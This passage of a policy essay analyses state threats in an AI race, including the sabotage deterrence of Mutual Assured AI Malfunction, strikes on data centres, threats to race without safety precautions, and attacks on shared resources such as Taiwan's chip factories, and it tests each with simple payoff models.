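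The leading state's payoffs also illustrate an objection that Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made soon after the proposal appeared. They argued that a state has little reason to halt its AI programme under threat, because halting means losing the programme for certain, while ignoring the threat means losing it only if the attack succeeds. In the example, if there were no risk of catastrophe, the leading state would settle only if it thought the attack had more than a 75 percent chance of working. Strikes with a 50 percent chance would leave it with an expected payoff of 80, so it would keep racing. Nearly all the deterrent effect of such strikes comes from the danger of a wider war, which makes the upper part of the ladder a form of brinkmanship.

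Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A threat aimed at the riskiest kinds of research may push a rival towards safer ones. Protecting a programme from sabotage takes money away from research, and a rival that ignores repeated attacks reveals how determined it is. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it faced such a response. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but in most of it they accept that the leading state may keep racing. A leading state should probably expect low-level sabotage if it races, and consider separately whether its rival would go further.

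### Sabotage short of war

Threats at the bottom of the escalation ladder, such as espionage, are easy to believe because intelligence services already spy on foreign technology. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A reply under their article defends MAIM and counts such theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

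A state also loses little by attempting covert sabotage. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a low chance of success does little to discourage an attack if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also have small effects.

David Abecassis examines the effects of sabotage in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Developers monitor a model closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both programmes. No form of sabotage,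 including physical strikes, halted AI development in any of these exercises. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players' assumptions about sabotage shape the results.

A trailing state may only need to delay the programme, though, rather than halt it. Sabotage that delayed American laboratories by nine months could erase their present lead over Chinese ones, provided the United States didn't slow China down in return.

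Repeated attacks could also succeed where a single one would not. Ten acts of covert sabotage, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, would have a 65 percent chance of stopping the programme and carry a total risk of catastrophe of about 1 percent. Racing on would then be worth 63 to the leading state, so it would prefer to settle. This is probably the best case for MAIM. However, it assumes that the tenth attack is as likely to work as the first, and a laboratory that has survived nine attacks should be better defended against another.

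Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country hit by nuclear missiles would know who had fired them, while the source of an AI-related attack might be hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a government that expects sabotage can be deterred even if it couldn't name the saboteur. They are right that anonymity doesn't stop sabotage from working. Anonymity also makes the threat easier to carry out, because it protects the attacker from retaliation.

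Early attacks may be meant to communicate a state's growing alarm, but an anonymous attack communicates very little because the victim may blame criminals, another country or its own engineers. If the trailing state claims responsibility to make a demand, it exposes itself to retaliation. Quiet sabotage is therefore more credible than a public threat of sabotage.

### Strikes on data centres

Physical attacks might do more lasting damage, and there is some precedent for them. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. A peacetime strike on American soil would be a far larger step than bombing sites in smaller states during an existing conflict.

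Mazarr and his colleagues consider the threat of such attacks not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI development is vulnerable. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They also say the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

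The two sides seem to have different aims in mind. Destroying a country's whole AI industry could well require hundreds of strikes, but setting back its most advanced project might require far fewer if that project depended on a few sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect that dependence to weaken, since developers could spread training across many places, move it after an attack and rebuild what they had lost. The trailing state would have to be confident that it knew how its rival's programme was laid out before it started a conflict.

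Retaliation is the larger problem. Mueller is confident that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. He also expects that bombing the attacker's AI facilities in return would not be enough to deter it, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI industry to destroy its rival's more valuable one. The leading state would have to threaten something the attacker valued more. In the example, the regime that could survive losing would launch strikes with a 50 percent chance of success only if the risk of catastrophe was below 13 percent, while the frightened regime would accept a risk of up to 68 percent.

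The location of data centres affects the risk that an attack on them would escalate. The MAIM proposal favours remote sites, which a rival could attack without killing many civilians. Mueller mentions the opposite approach of putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate. Remote sites would make any war less deadly, but they could also lower the risk of escalation enough for a fairly calm regime to attack.

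### Knowing when to attack

A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, meaning an act that would trigger the attack. The line suggested in the original proposal is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. Given technologists' recent warnings about automated research, that line may be close.

MIRI's Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react. Automation also increases smoothly, so a laboratory might never clearly cross the line. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less. He finds the proposed remedy circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

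Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a deterrent can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a trailing state might not notice that a laboratory had automated its research, and so might not know that it had reason to attack. A cyberattack that shut down the American power grid would be obvious to everyone, even if nobody had said in advance how large a blackout would justify retaliation.

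The speed of AI progress matters for the same reason. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that automated research could produce superintelligence too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster. Suppose a trailing state needs two months to detect the change and agree on an attack. If superintelligence arrives within three weeks, the state's threat is useless even if it is sincere. If the process takes a year, the state has time to escalate gradually.

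In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why it is hard to monitor a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for considerably less money than comparable American ones. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. A state that spies on a rival to monitor its progress can also easily appear to be trying to steal the technology.

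A trailing state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Arnold fears that each side might attack first because it expects the other to.

A made-up example shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leading state is making a bid for dominance, and that the trailing state's intelligence service would detect a real bid 80 percent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. If the alarm sounds, the chance of a real bid is only 47 percent (0.08 divided by 0.17).

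A cautious government would wait for better evidence, but the frightened regime in the table might not. If the bid is real, strikes gain it 74. If there is no bid and peace is worth 60, strikes with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe lower its payoff to 8, a loss of 52. It should therefore attack if the chance of a real bid is above 41 percent, so it could attack even when the alarm was more likely to be false than true.

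Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race to build superintelligence rather than MAIM. They may be right. For a leading state judging a threat, though, the cause matters less than the effect on assurance, because a trailing state that can't see whether its rival has stopped can't reliably promise not to attack.

### What leaders would have to believe

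Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when a government would use force over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Their framework has four variables:

- the shift in power that the government expects
- how well an attack would work
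- what an attack would cost
- how inevitable the government thinks conflict with the rival is, including extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger

All four factors have counterparts in the worked example. The expected shift in power and the likelihood of conflict determine how bad losing would be for the regime. The effectiveness of an attack is s, and its largest downside comes from e, the risk of catastrophe.

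According to passages quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), a newsletter on AI research, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Even then, they would have to believe that force could stop the rival without causing a general war. Slow adoption of AI by the economy and the armed forces would make an attack less likely.

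Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. These findings are good reason to doubt most threats from trailing states, but they offer those states little reassurance, because a government that expects the winner to attack its AI programme later has one more reason to act before the winner is ready.

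That worry has some basis. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. An American government that fell behind might therefore make much the same threats as a Chinese one.

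Many officials may not hold the beliefs that make an attack likely. Wildeford and Delaney argue that governments see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. A trailing state would have to be very confident that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage before it changed that view. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that norms will change as more officials do. They note that Mutual Assured Destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

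Their point is more persuasive about spying and preparing for an attack than about carrying one out. An intelligence agency can prepare to sabotage a data centre as part of its ordinary work, but carrying out the attack requires a ruler to decide to risk war. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy but does not yet dominate Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's.

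However, beliefs can change quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the emergence of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting edge favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark sees a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack. A leading state that boasts of imminent dominance may persuade its rival to carry out a threat that the rival would otherwise have dropped.

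### Nuclear weapons on either side

A trailing state could destroy far more of its rival's AI industry with nuclear weapons than with conventional ones, but the rival would almost certainly answer a nuclear attack on its own soil with nuclear weapons.

Suppose a nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of ending the AI programme. The regime that could survive losing would consider the strike only if the risk of catastrophe was below 21 percent, and the frightened regime only if it was below 79 percent. The risk would probably be close to 100 percent, so both regimes would do better to lose the race. A credible threat to sabotage a data centre therefore does not imply that the same state would use nuclear weapons against it.

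The leading state might also threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack or a conventional strike. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, which would make MAIM's more escalatory threats hard to believe.

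The American threat has the same weakness as the trailing state's, though. In the example, the leading state values a wrecked programme at 60 and nuclear war at −1000, so it would rather lose its programme than fight a nuclear war. Mueller argues that even a small chance of nuclear war can deter, but he also expects some attacks to be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure in advance which attacks would bring one. A threat of large conventional retaliation would be easier to believe, but carrying it out could begin an escalation that neither government intended.

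### Why Russia may be the harder case

China could use time gained by sabotage to catch up because it has its own AI industry, but Russia could not do much with nine extra months. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing rivals' best models.

Several of the usual restraints would also be weaker. The leading state could not punish Russia much by sabotaging Russian AI. It could not offer Russia an equal pause in research, because Russia has little research to pause. Stealing AI models would help Russia only if it had enough computing power to run them, and it might have to steal each new generation.

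Russia may therefore have little to gain from a single act of sabotage and more reason to consider a larger attack. But it might still not carry one out, because if Fearon is right that large nuclear forces would survive the AI race, a war with the United States could destroy the regime long before AI did.

The most believable Russian threat is persistent covert sabotage, a method Russia has already used in other conflicts. A Russian threat of open attack would become more credible if Russian leaders came to believe that their nuclear deterrent was about to fail and that stealing AI models would not save it. The leading state could try to prevent such an attack by giving Russia something to lose. Mueller suggests that reassurance and rewards may work better with other countries than between the United States and China. One such reward might be access to some of the benefits of American AI,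 provided Russia believed the access would continue.

### Hardening and dispersal

The leading state can also protect its programme by strengthening its defences, spreading out its data centres and keeping spare capacity. Specialists disagree about whether it should. The MAIM proposal warns against defences that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, since they could suggest that a state is preparing a bid for dominance. If a rival hardened its programme while refusing inspections and talks, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

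In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack, much as secure nuclear forces helped stabilise the Cold War. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity. In his earlier chapter, Mueller observes that most such measures add little to a state's ability to attack, so they should alarm a rival less than new weapons would.

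The effect on credibility depends on which attacks the defences stop. At the original odds, the frightened regime gains 135 from ten acts of covert sabotage and 74 from strikes on data centres, so it prefers sabotage. If better computer security cuts each act's chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent, the sabotage campaign is worth only 19, and the regime does better by escalating to strikes.

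Protecting the programme against physical attack as well would change the result again. If strikes still carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, they would stop being worthwhile for the frightened regime once their chance of success fell below 6 percent. Its threat to attack data centres would then not be credible. The regime could still raise the risk of war in other ways, but it could no longer hope to solve its problem by destroying the programme.

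That level of protection would be expensive. Mueller points out that a state pays most of the cost in advance, and that the defences may achieve little if they leave weak points. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may not want to pay for duplicate sites that slow them down. It would also be difficult to leave the industry vulnerable deliberately to reassure a rival, because the industry is large, already has some spare capacity and belongs to many firms.

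Hardening data centres would also take time. A trailing state that saw this happening might expect its chance of a successful attack to fall from 50 percent to 5 percent within two years. It would then have a reason to attack before the work was finished, and its threats would be most believable during that period. Backing up models and improving intruder detection carry less of this danger, because a laboratory can do both quickly and without visible construction.

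## Threats to race without safety precautions

A trailing state that cannot stop its rival's AI programme could try to speed up its own by dropping safety work and deploying its systems early. That would raise the chance that people lose control of an AI powerful enough to do vast harm worldwide. The state could announce this plan and offer to abandon it in return for a slower race. Unlike a nuclear ultimatum, this threat could benefit the state that carried it out, because it might win the race.

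### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, the finance scholar David Tan argues that even the prospect of extinction would not restrain the racers. In his model, either of two states can deploy a very powerful AI at any moment. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of winning, I the investment, and D the cost of ruin, which falls on both states. If the winner takes everything, the two options are worth

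deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from ruin, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, winning is worth 50, the investment is 10 and ruin is worth −400. Deploying first is worth −5 and letting the rival do it is worth −40, so each state rushes to deploy first, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the AI. If ruin were worth −4,000, the two options would be worth −365 and −400, and deploying first would still be better by 35.

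Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, the region runs from a prize of 11, where beating the rival becomes worthwhile, to 56, where deployment would make sense even without a rival. With the larger disaster, it runs from 11 to 456. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D.

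The algebra is correct, but the result depends on what the state thinks will happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at the same moment, with an AI just as likely to be safe. His model allows safety to improve with research time, but waiting gives nobody more time if the rival deploys at once. Ruin is therefore equally likely whether a state waits or races.

A state that threatens to abandon its precautions is saying that its own AI would be more dangerous than its rival's. Tan considers unequal safety, though mainly for developers who think they are the more careful ones. Their gain from deploying first grows by D, the loss from ruin, multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If D is 400 and a state thinks its AI is 95 percent safe and its rival's 90 percent, it gains an extra 20 by going first. For a reckless state facing the same rival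 with an AI that is only 85 percent safe, this term is −20, so the potential loss deters it from going first.

### When racing adds to the danger

A trailing state also cannot assume that it will win if it races. Let q now be the chance of ruin if it waits and r the chance if it races, allowing for any corners that its rival cuts in response. Let w be its chance of winning if it races, and S the value of coming second. Waiting is worth (1 − q)S − qD, and racing is worth (1 − r)[wV + (1 − w)S] − rD, so racing pays if

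(1 − r)[wV + (1 − w)S] − (1 − q)S > (r − q)D.

The left side is what the state gains by racing if ruin does not happen, multiplied by the chance that it does not. The right side is the loss from the extra danger.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 0, and the trailing state has a 20 percent chance of winning. If the chance of ruin is 10 percent whether or not the state races, the expected gain from racing is 18 and the expected loss from added risk is 0. The state then does better by racing however bad ruin would be, as Tan says. If racing raises the chance of ruin to 15 percent, the expected gain falls to 17. The expected loss from the added risk is 10 if ruin is a loss of 200, so the state still races, but 20 if ruin is a loss of 400, so it waits. Five percentage points of added risk are therefore enough to make the size of the disaster matter, and a warning shot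 that doubled the state's estimate of that loss from 200 to 400 would change its decision.

The table keeps the 20 percent chance of winning and the 10 percent chance of ruin from waiting. Its values for losing come from the running example, in which catastrophe is worth −200 to the trailing state.

| Trailing state | Value of coming second | Cost of ruin | Racing pays if the chance of ruin is below |
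|---|---|---|---|
| Can survive losing | 0 | 200 | 18% |
| Can survive losing, but has seen a frightening AI accident | 0 | 400 | 14% |
| Sees a 50% chance of its own fall | −150 | 200 | 55% |
| Considers losing as bad as ruin | −200 | 200 | 100% |

The regime in the third row was bluffing when it threatened certain nuclear war, but its threat to race recklessly would be sincere even if racing made ruin more likely than not. Unlike a state practising nuclear brinkmanship, it would not need to expect its rival to back down, because racing recklessly would give it a chance of winning.

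The case in the last row is probably rare. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. It suggests this preference could make racing somewhat more tempting in some cases, because a state that raced and lost would suffer less. But the preference makes racing less tempting for a trailing state that expects to lose if it waits, because it also makes waiting more bearable.

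These thresholds probably overstate how much risk a real state would accept, because it could usually race with precautions instead. Suppose the first regime in the table would have a 10 percent chance of winning even if it kept its precautions. Dropping them would then add only 10 percentage points to its chance of winning, and the regime would drop them only if the chance of ruin stayed below 14 percent, down from 18 percent.

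Dropping precautions may also save less time than the threat implies, because a hurried programme could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slowed it down. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling superhuman AI, and Tan treats this as evidence that developers are trading safety for speed. But one company's decision under commercial pressure is weak evidence of what a government would do.

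### How close the trailing state has to be

Earlier models showed that a state far behind has little reason to gamble. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

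When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to make it pointless for the second team to cut precautions to overtake it. The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.5 or more takes every precaution, because the second team could win only by accepting more risk than victory is worth. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows with enmity and, in most cases, with the number of teams.

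Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which each of two states can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it uses the technology early. In that case, the shared risk can fall once the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to act early to have a chance of winning.

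The condition above shows the same pattern. If the trailing state's chance of winning were 2 percent instead of 20, the regime that could survive losing would accept less than one extra percentage point of risk, and even the frightened regime's limit would fall from 55 percent to 18 percent.

A state that is far behind may also be unable to create much danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk depends on how far the more capable of two firms has moved ahead of what safety research can handle. A follower that races at full speed adds nothing to the risk until it overtakes the leader. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model assumes that both firms share the same level of safety knowledge and that a follower cannot increase the risk by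 ignoring it. It therefore leaves out the danger that a state that disabled its safeguards might lose control of an AI less advanced than its rival's.

A fairly close rival can take advantage of the leading state's caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares pausing with racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. In one of its four scenarios, called Subversion, the leading state fears disaster enough to pause, while the laggard keeps racing to try to overtake it. The laggard pauses too if it considers losing control of AI bad enough. Threats of reckless racing are therefore most worrying from a rival that is close behind, very hostile and less afraid of AI than the leading state.

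### Whether mutual restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan about large risks. In their RAND model, two equal countries each choose a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of being first. Acceleration is the better choice whatever the other country does if

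(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 20 percent, so the left side is 30.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay careful | 50 | 20 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 50 − c |

If c is below 30, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate even though both would be better off being careful. If c is above 30, the risk is high enough that neither wants to abandon restraint first, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, however, so the two countries still have to coordinate on restraint and trust each other to maintain it.

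Tan responds that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, while his model starts with the rival already accelerating. Their payoffs support him. In the right-hand column, c appears in both rows because one country's acceleration is enough to create the whole risk. It therefore cancels out, and accelerating is better by 30 whatever the value of c. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless country made disaster more likely. In the example, if that added risk lowered a country's payoff by more than 30, the country would do better to stay careful even against an accelerating rival.

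The disagreement is therefore about how much danger the trailing state would add. A trailing state may think it has little to lose by copying a leading state that already takes great risks. It should be more reluctant to race recklessly against a careful one, because it would then create most of the danger itself. A leading state can make this threat less believable by running a visibly careful programme, as long as its caution does not let its rival get close enough to win.

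A state can also make the threat defensively, by saying it will race only if the other side does. In the RAND model this threat is credible at any value of c, because accelerating is the best reply to acceleration. Abraham and colleagues show that it can support an agreement when countries choose repeatedly. Both countries stay careful, but if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that the prospect of a future race can lead firms to hold back now. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

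Such agreements weaken as AGI gets closer. In the repeated RAND game, careful countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress while they wait, and these returns matter less as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round. Tan expects inspections to calm both sides as long as they show that neither is close to deploying. If they later show that one side is nearly ready, the slower side may rush out an unsafe system. A threat to race recklessly could therefore lack credibility for years and then become credible within months, even if the government words it the same way throughout.

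### What a concession would have to change

If a trailing state would race without safety precautions whether or not it made a demand, saying so is a warning rather than a threat. The leading state could have worked out the danger for itself, so the warning gives the trailing state leverage only if some concession would change the trailing state's decision.

A trailing state's threat to race without safety precautions can sometimes be both sincere and effective, as long as the leading state trusts it to stop once satisfied. Suppose both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent if the trailing state is careful and 4 percent if it races, again with a 20 percent chance of winning. The trailing state gets about 11 by racing, −2 by waiting and 60 from a settlement, so it would race if refused and stop if satisfied. With the leading state's earlier values of 100 for winning, 0 for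 losing and −1000 for catastrophe, continuing is worth 89 against a careful rival but only about 37 against a reckless one, so it would rather settle for 70 than face a reckless rival. The result reverses if the leading state fears the settlement.

One concession the leading state could offer is a share of the prize. In the earlier case, racing raises the chance of ruin from 10 to 15 percent, and ruin means a loss of 200. If the leading state promised its rival something worth 32 for coming second, the rival would do better to wait. If the rival also had to share the prize if it won, 18 would be enough, because winning would be worth less to it.

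Tan's model requires larger shares, since sharing has to do all the work when ruin does not deter. The share that delays deployment until the two states' combined gains justify the risk is

f = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

With Tan's π at 90 percent, D at 400 and I at 10, the runner-up would need 44 percent of the prize, and that share approaches half as D grows. His other remedy is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a deposit worth twice the cost of ruin to each state. Tan admits that no company or government could afford the full amount. It is also hard to see who could collect even a smaller deposit from a nuclear-armed state.

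Prize-sharing also faces the commitment problem, since nothing would force the winner to share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes an exchange that avoids some of this difficulty, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology while the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, presumably because either side can stop cooperating if the other does. But when the rewards of technological leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range.

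A believable promise of survival could matter more to a frightened regime than a share of the profits. Suppose that racing would raise the chance of ruin to 30 percent. The regime that sees a 50 percent chance of its own fall if it loses would race, because it would accept up to a 55 percent chance of ruin. If it became confident that it would survive losing, it would accept only up to 18 percent, so it would wait even without a share of the profits.

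Help with safety is a riskier concession. Stafford and colleagues warn that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can encourage states to use it. If shared research lowered the risk of ruin from racing from 20 to 15 percent, the regime that can survive losing would start racing, and the actual chance of ruin would rise from 10 to 15 percent. The leading state would do better to make its help conditional on continued restraint, or to wait until it could offer a much larger improvement.

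### Whether governments make this threat

A threat to race recklessly would mean little from a government that was not already racing. Rendall and colleagues noted that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, although their plans do not amount to government ultimatums. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

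In Rendall and colleagues' account, the public statements closest to this threat come from the United States, where the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. They are arguing for accepting more risk, but they do not offer a rival anything in return for slowing down. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A government would not have to be fanatical to reason this way, since even the regime in the example that could survive losing would accept a risk of up to 18 percent.

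A trailing state also has reasons to race quietly. To make the threat work, it would have to tell the world that its own AI programme might cause a disaster, which could alarm its citizens and allies. It would also give its rival a better excuse for sabotage. In the simplest model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China already end up sabotaging each other, although both would grow faster by cooperating.

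## Threats to wreck resources that everyone uses

A weak state that cannot match its rival's armies or laboratories can often still damage something they both need. Shared resources tend to be exposed. Oil tankers pass within range of Iranian missiles, satellites follow predictable orbits, and Taiwan's chip factories stand close to the Chinese coast. The damage may hurt the rival more, since a richer and more advanced economy usually relies more on these resources.

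### Relative dependence

The natural test of a threat to wreck a shared resource is relative dependence, or how much the trailing state would lose compared with the leader. As in the worked example, hurting the rival more does not by itself make a threat credible. But in a race, the trailing state narrows the gap if it sets the leader back further than itself.

Suppose that wrecking the resource does 30 units of harm to the trailing state, but has a probability s of saving it from losing the race and leaving it otherwise as well off as a settlement would. For the regime that can survive losing, the expected benefit is 60s, which exceeds the harm only if s is above 50 percent. For the regime that sees a 50 percent chance of falling if it loses, the expected benefit is 210s, so s only has to be above about 14 percent.

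If the trailing state can keep the damage going and stop it later, relative dependence also affects who can hold out longer. The number of weeks each would hold out, like critical risks, can be compared between governments. Suppose the disruption lowers the trailing state's payoff by 3 a week and the leading state's by 2. Settling instead of winning lowers the leading state's payoff by 30, so it would rather settle at once than hold out for more than 15 weeks. A settlement is worth 60 to the trailing state, so it would hold out for up to 20 weeks. The frightened regime would hold out for up to 70.

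Analysts have to weigh each side's losses against what it is fighting for, because a poor and frightened state may outlast a rich one that is suffering much less.

### Chip factories in Taiwan

The best-known plan to wreck a shared resource comes from *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021). To deter China from invading Taiwan, the paper proposed that Taiwan and the United States prepare to make the island worthless to an invader, chiefly by destroying the factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so it stood to lose a good deal from their destruction.

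According to a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy for deterring a Chinese invasion* (2022), the plan is attractive because it does not depend on American willingness to fight. This removes one common reason to doubt the threat. A Taiwanese government close to defeat would also be about to lose the factories, so it would sacrifice less by destroying them than it seems, although the people of Taiwan would still have to live with the result.

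American critics doubted that losing TSMC would matter enough to Beijing. Gatestone Institute's *Destroying Taiwan* argues that Xi Jinping would take the island even if he had to make it uninhabitable. China's Taiwan Affairs Office said in December 2021 that reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". Beijing would say that even if it were untrue, but its claim to Taiwan is decades older than the company.

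The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects to destroying TSMC's factories because Taiwan's own forces would need advanced chips for their missiles during the war, and argues for a chip embargo on China instead. Taiwanese officials have also rejected the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that nobody needed to blow up TSMC, because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment. The following year the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities. Chiu's objection is probably the most damaging, since a threat to destroy the factories is hard to believe if Taiwan says it will protect them.

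A China that was losing the AI race could threaten to wreck Taiwan's chip factories. China's growing domestic chip supply makes this threat more plausible than it was in 2021. Huawei now designs AI chips that Chinese factories make, and American export controls restrict what Chinese laboratories can buy from abroad. American AI developers, by contrast, still depend heavily on Taiwan.

Suppose the leading state adds 70 units of computing power a year and the trailing state adds 10, which matches the seven-to-one American advantage that Dan Wang estimates. If both get 90 percent of their chips from Taiwan, losing the factories there cuts their additions to 7 and 1, and the ratio doesn't change. If the trailing state gets only half of its chips there, the additions fall to 7 and 5, and the leading state's advantage in new computing power shrinks to 1.4 to one.

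However, the chips already in data centres would keep working. If the leading state started with 140 units and the trailing state with 20, then a year after the attack they would have 147 and 25, and the ratio would have fallen only from 7 to about 5.9. After five years it would be 3.9. The attack would do little for a state that expected to lose the race within months.

An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would deprive China of chips for its electronics industry as well as for AI, and it would mean war with Taiwan and perhaps the United States. A blockade that stopped chips from leaving would be a smaller step, and China could lift it. Both threats will become less effective as the United States builds more chip factories at home.

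### Satellites in low Earth orbit

Low Earth orbit, which extends to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres, contains most of the world's satellites. These include nearly 10,000 Starlink satellites, by Supercluster's count. Starlink, a private network, has given Ukraine an advantage in its war with Russia.

US intelligence said in 2024 that Russia seemed to be developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. SatNews' *FAQ* (2024) explains that the explosion would disable or destroy satellites, probably with an electromagnetic pulse, without threatening anything on the ground. In 1962, an American nuclear test in space called Starfish Prime created a radiation belt that damaged about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Britain's first.

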